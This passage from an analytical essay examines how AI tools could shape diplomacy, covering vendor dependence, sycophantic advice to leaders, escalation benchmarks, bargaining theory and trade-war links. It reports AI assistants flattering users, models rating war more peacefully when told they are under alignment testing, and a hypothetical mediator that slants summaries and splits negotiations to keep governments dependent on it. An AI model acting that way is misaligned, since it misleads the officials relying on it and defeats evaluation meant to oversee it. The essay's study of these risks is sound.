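AI might instead narrow the gap between large and small states. A delegation of three can attend only three of twelve parallel sessions at a climate summit. If software transcribes and summarises the other nine, the delegation can follow all twelve. Large delegations can buy the same software, but they gain less because they already have someone in every session.

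In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals work on product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This gives some support to the idea that a delegation short of people to read documents might gain a great deal from AI. But negotiating a treaty is different from developing a product, and a summary can't replace the private conversations in which a delegate learns what another government will really accept.

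Perlman's question applies here too. A ministry that has never had a treaty lawyer has no such expertise to lose, and depending on AI may be better than signing texts that nobody has read. But with the tool's help, the ministry may sign agreements too complex for its staff to administer alone. If the service then ended, the ministry would be worse off than before it bought the tool, because it would still have to meet the obligations.

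### Contracts, exit plans and practice without the tool

Before it relies on an AI tool, a ministry can settle what limits the vendor may place on its use, the question that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. The contract should list what the vendor will not let the tool do, say who may change that list, and require notice of any change to the underlying model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a buyer otherwise gets the developer's values along with the product, even when the product works as intended.

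One recommendation is for governments to buy from several developers. Open-weight models, which a government can run on its own computers and adapt, may also offer some protection. A group of small states could share one adapted model. But these states would still depend on a few chip makers, would do without the support large vendors provide, and would have to agree on whose values to build into the model.

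Governments need to rehearse their plans for leaving an AI supplier, because the Pentagon missed its six-month deadline even though other suppliers were available. A ministry could move one live treaty file to a rival system each year and count the days until staff could work normally. If that took 40 days, a 30-day notice period in the contract would be too short. Two governments that share an AI mediator should also agree in advance what happens to the talks if either stops using it.

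Staff also need practice to keep their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. A treaty office could similarly do its ordinary, low-risk work without AI for one week a year.

A week without the tool would lose the office little time. If 20 officials each save 26 minutes a day, as the British civil servants reported, together they save about 250 working days a year, and the week would give up about six of them. The office could record how long each task took and how many conflicting clauses reviewers missed, then compare the results with the previous year's. It should report the juniors' results separately, because they could reveal a loss of skill years before the first experienced lawyer retires without a successor.

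## Agreeable AI advice in foreign-policy decisions

AI could damage relations between governments by agreeing too readily with a leader's plans. For example, a leader considering a blockade of a port might describe the plan to an ordinary assistant, be told that it is sound, and go ahead with more confidence than the facts justify. This requires only an assistant that tends to agree with its user, as many do, and a user with the power to act. It could happen without a shared mediator, racketeering, complex treaties or a loss of skill.

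### Why advisers agree with their superiors

The economist Canice Prendergast explained in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) why sensible organisations end up with flatterers. A manager who can't measure the quality of a subordinate's research compares the report with his own impression and rewards a close match. A subordinate who has some idea of what the manager thinks can therefore do better by moving the report towards that view. The temptation grows as pay depends more on the comparison. Paying everyone the same would remove the temptation, but it would also remove a reason to work hard at finding the answer.

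Preference training can teach a model to agree with its users, as a subordinate might learn to agree with a manager. Someone rating an answer about a neighbouring state's intentions usually can't check it, so the rating depends partly on whether the answer fits what the rater already believes. Users also often state their opinion in the question, so the model doesn't have to guess it as a subordinate would.

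An AI can be agreeable without sounding flattering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms of agreement such as leaving out concerns that would be uncomfortable to raise and matching the user's certainty whatever the evidence. A minister who asked for help with an ultimatum might get an accurate, well-written draft that never mentions how the other side could retaliate.

### Confidence without information

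Suppose a leader thinks a blockade has a 60 per cent chance of making a neighbour give way, and an adviser agrees. How much more confident the leader should become depends on how likely the adviser was to agree anyway:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the plan will work ÷ chance of agreement if it will fail)

A 60 per cent chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. The table applies the formula to three invented advisers:

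| Adviser | Agrees if the plan will work | Agrees if it will fail | Leader's belief after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Agrees automatically half the time, otherwise independent | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A leader who mistakes an adviser that always agrees for an independent one will raise their belief from 60 to 86 per cent without having learned anything. If the adviser agrees automatically only half the time, an objection from it should still lower the leader's belief from 60 to 27 per cent, as an independent adviser's objection would.

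Suppose the leaders of two rival states each think they have a 60 per cent chance of prevailing. At least one is overconfident, since their chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If each consults an AI assistant that always agrees, and mistakes it for an independent adviser, their estimates rise to a total of about 172 per cent, and neither sees much reason to compromise. This could happen even if both leaders used the same model in separate conversations.

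Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) explains why such errors can persist. People tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and leaders do this when judging their rivals' intentions. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises Jervis as arguing that these biases often turn harmless beginnings into spirals of hostility. A leader who mistakes a neighbour's naval exercise for the start of an invasion might ask an assistant how to respond to the invasion. If the assistant plans the response without questioning the premise, the leader mobilises, the neighbour mobilises in return, and the leader's fear seems confirmed. An agreeable assistant could also reassure a complacent leader that real preparations for war were only an exercise.

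### What leaders and officials ask chatbots

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After criticism in Sweden, his spokesman said Kristersson did not give the tools sensitive information. Asking for the opposite view is a good defence against an agreeable assistant, if he does it regularly.

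*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the campaigning research organisation AlgorithmWatch, reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude. He described giving the chatbot his unstructured thoughts, asking it to organise them and add two or three ideas, and repeating this four or five times. This is a riskier habit because each conversation starts from his own view. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

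New Scientist magazine had more success in Britain, where it obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. In one, he asked for the definition of digital inclusion, a question that contains no opinion for an assistant to agree with. In another, he asked why small businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which assumes they were. The government rejected later, broader requests as vexatious.

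These accounts show that senior politicians use chatbots to help them think, and that the public can seldom find out what the politicians asked. None of the accounts describes a foreign-policy decision.

### The American tariffs of April 2025

The best-known claim that a chatbot influenced foreign policy is about the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out that each country's rate was half the ratio of the US goods trade deficit with that country to US imports from it, with a minimum of 10 per cent. If the United States bought $10 billion of goods from a country and sold it $4 billion, the deficit would be $6 billion, or 60 per cent of imports, and the tariff would be 30 per cent. The rule produced high rates for some very poor countries that can afford few American goods.

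Several chatbots gave much the same rule when people asked how to use tariffs to correct trade deficits, but they also warned that the rule was simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch thinks the administration probably used a chatbot's answer, but calls the case "admittedly unprovable".

The administration gave a different account of how the tariff rates were calculated. The Office of the US Trade Representative published a formula with two extra terms, one for how strongly demand for imports responds to prices and one for how much of a tariff reaches those prices. It set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they cancel out. A White House official told reporters that the president's Council of Economic Advisers had calculated the rates. Neither statement mentions AI, so neither is a specific denial that it was used.

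The match between the rule and the chatbots' answers is weak evidence. An economist told to turn trade deficits into tariffs by the next morning might well come up with the same rule. The people who questioned the chatbots also knew what answer they were looking for, which may have affected how they worded the question.

Even if a chatbot supplied the rule, flattery may have had little to do with it. The chatbots accepted the premise that tariffs should eliminate each deficit, but they warned against the method. If someone copied the formula and left out the warning, a less agreeable chatbot would not have helped.

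### Which way models lean in a crisis

A model can give dangerous advice because it is biased towards force or because it agrees with a user who favours force. For example, one model might rate the case for a military strike at 70 out of 100 for every official who asks. Another might rate it at 30 for an official who states no view, 55 for one who favours the strike and 10 for one who opposes it. Only the second model is sycophantic, and how dangerous it is depends on who is asking. Training for approval can explain its sycophancy, but gives no particular reason to expect the first model's bias towards force.

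Most published tests measure only which policies a model tends to favour. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a project of CSIS and the data company Scale AI. According to KIOS, GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, while versions of Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation up to 45 per cent of the time. The models tended to recommend less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

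*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test by the same two organisations, tested eight later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. In the 2025 benchmark, the United States was among the countries that got more forceful advice. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of force, so the change may not be a reversal in the models' advice. Some of the variation between countries may also reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

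The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and not in others. A determined leader could exploit this by asking repeatedly. If a model supports a nuclear threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that supports it, even if the model never takes the user's opinion into account.

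Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one, because time pressure made it far more aggressive. The models were playing to win rather than advising anyone, so this study too is evidence about their own tendencies, not about the advice they would give.

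*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the most recent test. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped. A ministry that mentions its safety test in the prompt may therefore get more peaceful answers than its officials will get when they use the model later.

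Without that sentence, the probability of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than anything else, including civilian deaths. In practice, the official asking for advice would often supply that probability, so an overconfident leader could get overconfident advice even from a model that was not sycophantic.

### Whether models follow the user's opinion

To measure sycophancy, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change what the user says. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with 13 models and 450 policy questions, a fifth of them about diplomacy. Some prompts gave the user's opinion, some described the kind of voter the user was, some did both and some did neither. A panel of three AI models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The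 table shows how much further right the answers were for a right-leaning user than for a left-leaning one:

| Model | Shift with the user's stated opinion | Shift with the user's political identity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −5.2 | 15.8 |

Kimi's answers shifted away from opinions that users stated but toward opinions it could infer from their identity. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to stated opinions generally responded less to identity. A diplomat who left their opinion out of a question could still get a slanted answer if the assistant knew their party or employer.

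Stated opinions also made the answers more one-sided. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18 to 38 per cent, and the share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 to 28 per cent. But Fu and colleagues measured positions in American party politics, which are weak evidence of whether advice makes war more likely. They also tested single answers from mostly smaller or older models, and their AI judges agreed only moderately with people.

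AlgorithmWatch ran a small test closer to an official's work, asking a model to draft replies to the offices of two German politicians and say in each which position on AI regulation the evidence supported. The model told Saskia Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Friedrich Merz's office that it favoured caution, with medium confidence both times. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two offices' emails also expressed opposite worries, so the model may have been following the stated opinions. Other versions of the test did not produce a reversal.

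In another of its tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute and 0.58 when it came from a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model treated such an argument as implausible from that source. People, by contrast, often take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone they would expect to reject it. If a model marked down a hawkish general's case for restraint in the same way, it would weaken some of the most useful advice a leader can get.

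None of these tests varies an official's opinion about an international crisis and measures whether the AI's advice shifts to match it. The 2026 nuclear benchmark could do this. Its questions about arms control and about acquiring nuclear weapons always include a local official's opinion, so the researchers would only need to add versions with the opposite opinion and with no opinion.

A model's bias on escalation may be easier to correct than its sycophancy. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that users could take simple steps to bring a model's advice on escalation into line with their aims. This is useful when the user has judged the crisis correctly, but if the user has misread it, a model that adapts to their aims may only make the mistake more persuasive.

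### Dissent, staff review and rival advisers

The strongest evidence that agreeable advice may do little harm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI system before deciding. The system was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their first leaning, and the gap between those who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the gap to grow.

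This is probably because even a one-sided answer contained something participants hadn't thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, most of this benefit disappeared, but it still didn't push people further apart than no conversation did. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so training for approval may stop short of producing extreme flattery.

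Confidence rose too, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. Accuracy also improved where the researchers could check it, so some of the increase was justified. Foreign policy more often resembles the tasks without a correct answer, where nobody can tell whether greater confidence is justified. A head of government may also know far more about a crisis than these participants knew about their tasks, so the assistant would have less to add.

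Human advisers flatter leaders too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more sycophantic than human ones, by 5.68 to 4.81, but neither kind of advice changed how they behaved when money was at stake. A minister's staff have more reason to flatter than an adviser in an experiment, because the minister can affect their careers. An AI assistant has no career at risk when a leader asks it to criticise a plan, and the leader can ask without anyone else knowing.

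Staff review is a limited safeguard because reviewers may not know what to look for. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance in Germany, Britain and the European Union often requires human oversight without saying what reviewers should check. A reviewer who checked the minister's ultimatum only for false statements would approve it, because its fault is an omission. Reading the prompt as well would help, because the reviewer might notice that the minister never asked about retaliation.

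Rival advisers help only if they reach their conclusions separately. If three independent advisers, each right 80 per cent of the time, all supported the blockade, the leader's confidence in it should rise from 60 to about 99 per cent. If all three had pasted the leader's memo into an assistant that always agrees, then passed on its reply, the leader's confidence should stay at 60 per cent. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that share vendors may also share failures, so a second opinion from an ally's foreign ministry might come from the same model. A leader could guard against this by giving each adviser the facts without the plan and asking them to record their own view before they consult any AI.

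## From weaker negotiators to less trade and more war

Claim 6 is that trade and peace suffer and no state can escape the problem on its own. Critch and Russell explain the wars in their story only by "diminished incentives to cooperate". Research unrelated to AI gives some support to the idea that weaker diplomacy reduces trade. The evidence that less trade leads to war is mixed, and states have more ways to escape the problem than the story suggests.

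### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money. Two states that fight over a province and end up dividing it would both have been better off if they had agreed on that division beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war must therefore show what stopped the sides from reaching such a deal, not just that each had something to gain by fighting.

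He gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that state A wins, and let a and b be the two states' costs of war. A prefers peace if its share is above p − a, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + b. The deals between these limits form the bargaining range, which has width a + b. So a range exists whenever war costs anything, provided that leaders don't enjoy gambling and the states can divide the prize.

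Fearon finds three ways in which rational leaders could still end up at war:

- **Private information.** Each leader knows things about their own forces and determination that the other does not, and can get a better deal by exaggerating. If both states in the example are certain of winning, each demands at least $80 of the $100, and no split satisfies them.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal may be better than war for both sides, but one of them would have a reason to break it later, so the other refuses to sign.
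- **Indivisible stakes.** The two sides may be unable to share the thing they want, such as a throne.

Fearon thinks stakes that can't be divided rarely explain a war, because states can usually pay each other or make concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

He leaves aside leaders who misjudge the facts, as a flattered leader might, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm. He considers the second kind very important in practice.

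### What a poor mediator could make worse

Even a good mediator has trouble with private information, because a state that bluffs to its rival will bluff to the mediator too. A poor mediator could also add misunderstandings. If its vague wording lets both governments believe they have won control of the same fishing ground, they will discover the misunderstanding when their coastguards meet there.

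Complex agreements could have a similar effect. Fearon notes that military analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions because the world is complicated. He calls this an entirely plausible cause of war, though he does not count it as a fully rational one. Two governments could read the same 200 provisions differently and each conclude that the other was cheating. This may be the most direct route from claim 4 to claim 6.

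A mediator that keeps reopening agreements would also weaken commitments. Suppose one state would give another an island in return for twenty years of fishing rights. If every earlier bargain between them has changed within months, the first state has good reason to doubt that the rights will last, and it may keep the island and leave the dispute unresolved. A mediator that reliably monitored compliance would make the same bargain easier to trust.

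Stakes can become harder to divide when a mediator handles every dispute separately. One state may care most about a river and its neighbour about tariffs, so a single negotiation covering both issues could satisfy both states. An AI mediator rewarded for the number of sessions would have a reason to keep the issues apart, and each negotiation would then have a winner and a loser.

The argument so far doesn't require trade to fall, but Critch and Russell's own explanation does, because states that trade less have less to lose by fighting. Suppose that $5 of the $20 cost of war in Fearon's example is lost trade. That proportion is realistic for a very large war. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, cites an estimate by Glick and Taylor that lost trade added roughly a third to the cost of the Second World War for the average country that fought in it.

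If all that trade disappeared, war would cost each side $15 instead of $20. The range of acceptable deals would shrink from $30–$70 to $35–$65, which still leaves plenty of possible deals. Losing trade would therefore lead to war only in combination with something else, such as overconfidence. If each side thinks it has a 68 per cent chance of winning and war costs $20, each expects fighting to be worth $48 and demands at least that much in a deal. The two demands add up to $96 of the $100 at stake, so a deal is just possible. If war costs $15, the demands add up to $106 and no deal can meet both.

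A modest fall in trade makes much less difference. If trade fell by a tenth, the cost of war would fall from $20 to $19.50. The highest confidence both sides could have and still reach a deal would drop from 70 to 69.5 per cent. The Corrupt Mediator would have to greatly reduce trade, or make leaders much more overconfident, before this effect alone caused many wars.

### What happens when an ambassador leaves

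Nobody can yet compare governments that have lost their negotiating skill because of AI with governments that have not. *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) offers the nearest substitute, a study of what happens when American ambassadors leave their posts. It covers countries that had normal diplomatic relations with the United States from 1960 to 2014, but the conflict data end in 2010.

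Malis argues that an ambassador usually cares more than anyone else in the government about good relations with the host country and has the standing to push for them. When the ambassador leaves, an acting official with less influence runs the embassy. Malis counted a year as a turnover year if the post was vacant for any part of it. He measured conflict by militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force short of war against another.

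About 1 per cent of countries entered such a dispute with the United States in years without a turnover, compared with 1.9 per cent in turnover years. This comparison could mislead, because a government that expects trouble may withdraw its ambassador or keep one in place. Malis therefore used the State Department's custom of moving ambassadors after three years. An ambassador who arrived in 2001 was likely to leave in 2004 whatever was happening between the two countries, so Malis could isolate the departures caused by routine rotation.

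In the ordinary statistical comparison, which controlled for other causes of conflict, a turnover raised the risk of a dispute by 0.9 percentage points and lowered American exports to the country by 2.3 per cent. The comparison based on the three-year rotation gave larger but imprecise estimates of 2.2 percentage points and about 10 per cent. As a check, Malis looked at the years just before and after each scheduled departure and found no similar effect.

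One of his cases is the United States and Canada, which had four militarised disputes over fishing waters between 1979 and 1997. Three coincided with a change of American ambassador. James Blanchard, who was ambassador until spring 1996, had calmed a quarrel over salmon by persuading the White House to limit the American catch. He left without a permanent settlement, and the post stayed vacant into the following year. In May 1997 Canada's coast guard began seizing American fishing boats. Canadian fishermen then blockaded a ferry route to Alaska, and the Americans eventually resumed negotiations.

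The case shows that a capable person can leave behind the kind of dependence the Corrupt Mediator creates, since Blanchard's temporary solutions worked only while someone kept attending to them. A single case is not enough to show that an ambassador would have prevented the seizures.

The results partly fit claim 6, since they suggest that weaker diplomacy can reduce trade and increase conflict even when the two countries' underlying interests stay the same. But an ambassador's departure leaves a temporary gap, while a ministry's loss of skill could last for decades. An AI mediator would also always be available, so it might prevent the breaks in attention that Malis studied. It would be worse at replacing an ambassador's influence at home, because software cannot go to the White House and argue on its own authority for a lower salmon catch.

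Governments create such gaps even without AI. Pardee School's *Garčević Comments on the Current State of US Diplomacy and the Balkans* (2026) reports that the United States had about 80 ambassadorial vacancies in early 2026. If Malis's estimates still applied and each vacancy counted as one turnover, the vacancies would add between 0.7 and 1.8 militarised disputes in a year. Most such disputes never become wars.

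### How much trade a bad agreement could cost

Countries that have trade agreements with each other tend to trade much more. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, compared pairs of countries while controlling for factors such as size, distance, language and colonial history. Pairs with a preferential trade agreement traded between 53 and 73 per cent more than pairs without one, depending on the method.

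If the agreements caused the whole difference, trade between members would fall by 35 to 42 per cent when an agreement stopped working. The true effect is probably smaller, because countries tend to sign agreements with partners they would trade with anyway. Tariff cuts can also stay in force when an agreement becomes too complex for officials to manage, and importers can benefit from them without understanding the rest of the treaty.

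The table compares this upper limit with other influences on trade. The figures for quarrels and wars come from studies that Thoenig reviews:

| Event | Estimated change in trade |
|---|---|
| A US ambassador leaves | US exports to that country fall by 2 to 10% |
| France and the United States quarrel over Iraq, 2002–03 | Trade between them falls by about 9% |
| A trade agreement stops working | Trade between members falls by 42% at most |
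| Two countries have an armed dispute, 1950–2000 | Trade between them falls by about 38% at first |
| Countries go to war, 1870–1997 | Trade falls by 85% between enemies and by 12% with neutral countries |

A mediator that only made diplomacy worse would probably have an effect nearer the top of the table than the bottom. The lost trade would matter to exporters but would be hard to notice beside the losses from a war or from tariffs like the American ones of April 2025. For example, Russia and Ukraine came into conflict in 2014, and Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7 per cent in 2012 to 9.9 per cent in 2016.

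These figures also show that war reduces trade, so in a region where trade is falling and conflict is rising, the conflict may be causing the fall in trade, which is the reverse of claim 6. Researchers would need to know which came first, but even that might not settle the matter, because businesses can start to withdraw before fighting starts. On one of their measures, Martin and colleagues found that trade was already below its normal level three years before a dispute.

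### Whether trade prevents war

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade leads to peace because nations that trade come to depend on each other. Martin and colleagues found that this is only partly true. Trade between two neighbours makes them need each other's goods, so they would lose more from a war. Trade with the rest of the world reduces that loss, because each can then buy those goods elsewhere.

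They tested the idea on 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year between 1950 and 2000. To reduce the chance that they were measuring the effect of war on trade, they used trade figures from four years earlier. Pairs of countries that traded more with each other had a lower risk of a militarised dispute, while pairs that traded more with other countries had a higher risk. Both effects were strongest for countries close to each other.

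The evidence that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk of conflict between two countries is firmer than the evidence that trade between them lowers it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the first effect remained, but the second was no longer clear. They suspect that poor trade data for countries in conflict hid the second effect, and report that a different method, designed partly to deal with such errors, supports both findings.

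Over about thirty years of globalisation, countries traded more with both their neighbours and everyone else. Martin and colleagues estimate that the net effect was to raise the risk of conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart by about 20 per cent. The risk for such pairs was around 5 per cent a year, so the increase was about one percentage point. The effect was very small for distant countries.

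So the Corrupt Mediator's effect on war depends on whose trade declines, which the story does not specify. If the governments using the mediator trade less with each other and turn to suppliers elsewhere, both effects Martin and colleagues found make conflict between them more likely. If each government trades less with the whole world, the two effects work against each other, and conflict between neighbours might even become less likely.

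The historical patterns are also mixed, and none of them establishes a cause. Thoenig compares world trade with the frequency of armed disputes over two centuries. Trade grew in the late nineteenth century while conflicts were common, and both declined between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew while conflicts became less frequent. Military spending fits the optimistic view better, since it has tended to fall as a share of the economy when trade has grown.

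Trade agreements might also keep the peace regardless of how much trade they create. In *The geography of conflicts and free trade agreements*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2010) argue that an agreement gives governments a political forum as well as more to lose from conflict. An AI mediator that replaced meetings between officials with separate sessions at a screen could remove the forum while leaving the agreement in place. But in most of the comparisons in the 2008 study, members of free trade areas did not have clearly fewer disputes than other countries once the researchers accounted for trade levels.

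Thoenig describes another way trade and peace could decline together. A government that fears war buys less from a rival so that a war would hurt it less. The two countries then have less to lose by fighting, which makes war more likely and gives both a reason to cut trade further. This cycle can start without AI, but it would look much like the end of the Corrupt Mediator story.

### Whether two states can leave together

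"No one country is able to negotiate its way out" does not mean that two countries can't. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep the mediator. In each cell, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets:

| | B keeps the mediator | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the mediator** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **A leaves** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps the mediator, A gets 2 by keeping it and 0 by leaving it, so A should keep it. If B leaves it, A gets 3 by leaving it and 2 by keeping it, so A should leave it. The same is true for B. Both states keeping the mediator and both leaving it are stable outcomes, because neither state gains by switching alone. Critch and Russell are right that a single state could be stuck, but the two would do better by leaving together, which gives each of them 3 instead of 2.

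Talking should help them reach it. A state that keeps the mediator gets 2 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by tricking the other into leaving. If B promises to leave, A therefore has little reason to suspect a trick. A should leave if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise, because 3 × ⅔ = 2.

The result changes if a state that keeps the tool while the other gives it up gets 4 instead of 2, perhaps because its software finds weaknesses in the other side's unaided drafts. Keeping the tool is then better whatever the other state does, and each state has a reason to promise to give it up and then keep it. This is one of Fearon's commitment problems. The states would need a way to check that both had given up the tool, or a penalty for a state that had not.

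Leaving can also be costly. If it costs each state 0.5, A needs to be more than 83 per cent sure that B will leave too before leaving is worthwhile. If it costs more than 1, both states are worse off even if they leave together. But these figures cover a single period. If the benefits come every year and the cost comes once, a cost of 4 is recovered in four years, though a minister facing an election in two years may not want to wait.

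The mediator could keep both states using it by influencing what they believe about each other. If it summarises B's firm promise to leave as cautious interest, A's confidence that B will leave might fall from 80 to 60 per cent, enough to make A stay. Training a system on engagement would reward such summaries. The governments can avoid this by discussing their departure in person, without the mediator, while they still have people able to do so.

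Larger groups find it harder to leave. If ten states use the mediator and leaving is worthwhile only if all of them leave, each has to trust the other nine to do so. Even if a state thinks each of the others has an independent 95 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that all nine leave is about 63 per cent, just below the two in three it needs to justify leaving itself. An agreement that takes effect only when all ten have ratified it removes this problem, because no state has to leave first.

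### Exits the story leaves out

Countries can reduce some of the harm without negotiating. A country can cut its own tariffs, as Britain did when it repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. This lowers prices for its consumers, but it does not open other countries' markets to its exporters, and it gives up a concession the country might have used in bargaining. A country can also trade more with states that do not use the mediator, though on Martin and colleagues' findings, that could make conflict with its neighbours slightly more likely.

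Two governments could also replace an agreement they no longer understand with a shorter one. They might keep the ten tariff cuts that account for most of their trade, let the rest lapse, and add clauses again only when a dispute required them. They would lose some useful exceptions, and industries that relied on them would object. But the new text would be short enough for a small team to check.

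Human arbitration would suit disputes over what an existing clause means. Each government could choose one arbitrator, and those two could choose a third. The arbitrators would need the negotiating records, so a ministry whose vendor holds them would first have to get them back. Arbitration is slow and one side loses, but when the panel has to give written reasons, both governments learn more about their agreement.

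Switching to a rival supplier is the least disruptive way to leave the current one, if the two governments can agree on a replacement. They could also each use a different tool and exchange only the finished text, so that neither vendor controlled the whole negotiation. Pozniak and Sania warn that government purchasing rules can make it hard for new companies to enter the market. A ministry might therefore have no tested rival to turn to unless it had already given smaller contracts to other suppliers.

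Fearon's point about payments also applies here. If leaving the mediator would save one state far more than another, the first could pay some of the second's costs. For example, a large exporter might pay for treaty lawyers in a neighbouring country's small ministry. The Corrupt Mediator story ends as Critch and Russell describe only if every one of these ways out stays closed, too expensive or overlooked for many years.

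### How the six claims multiply

The table uses the same invented chances as the opening example, 50 or 80 per cent for each claim given the ones before it, and shows how the total falls step by step:

| Claims that have all come true | 50% at each step | 80% at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 25% | 64% |
| Claims 1 to 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| Claims 1 to 4 | 6.3% | 41% |
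| Claims 1 to 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Claims 1 to 6 | 1.6% | 26% |

Claim 3 is much more likely if the system already creates work for itself than it is overall, so using the overall probability of dependence would make the story seem less likely than it is.

The estimate also depends on how one divides the story. Claim 6 contains at least three events: trade falls, wars become more frequent, and no state can get out on its own. If each had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, claim 6 would have a 12.5 per cent chance. Even with 80 per cent for each of the other five claims, the whole story would then have about a 4 per cent chance. A reader who thinks falling trade almost always leads to war would give claim 6 a higher chance.

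Partial harm requires only claims 3 and 5 to be true. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of both is 25 per cent. If Malis's results carry over, a government that could no longer negotiate without a tool, even an honest one, might lose some exports and have a few more disputes with its neighbours.

A country with weak negotiators can also lose a great deal without losing trade or going to war. In Thoenig's simulations, the probability of war is usually extremely small, but the concessions that states make to avoid it can be substantial. In the $100 example, an experienced team might see that its rival would settle for half. A team that could no longer judge the rival's determination might accept $35, which is $15 less, because it could expect only $30 from fighting.
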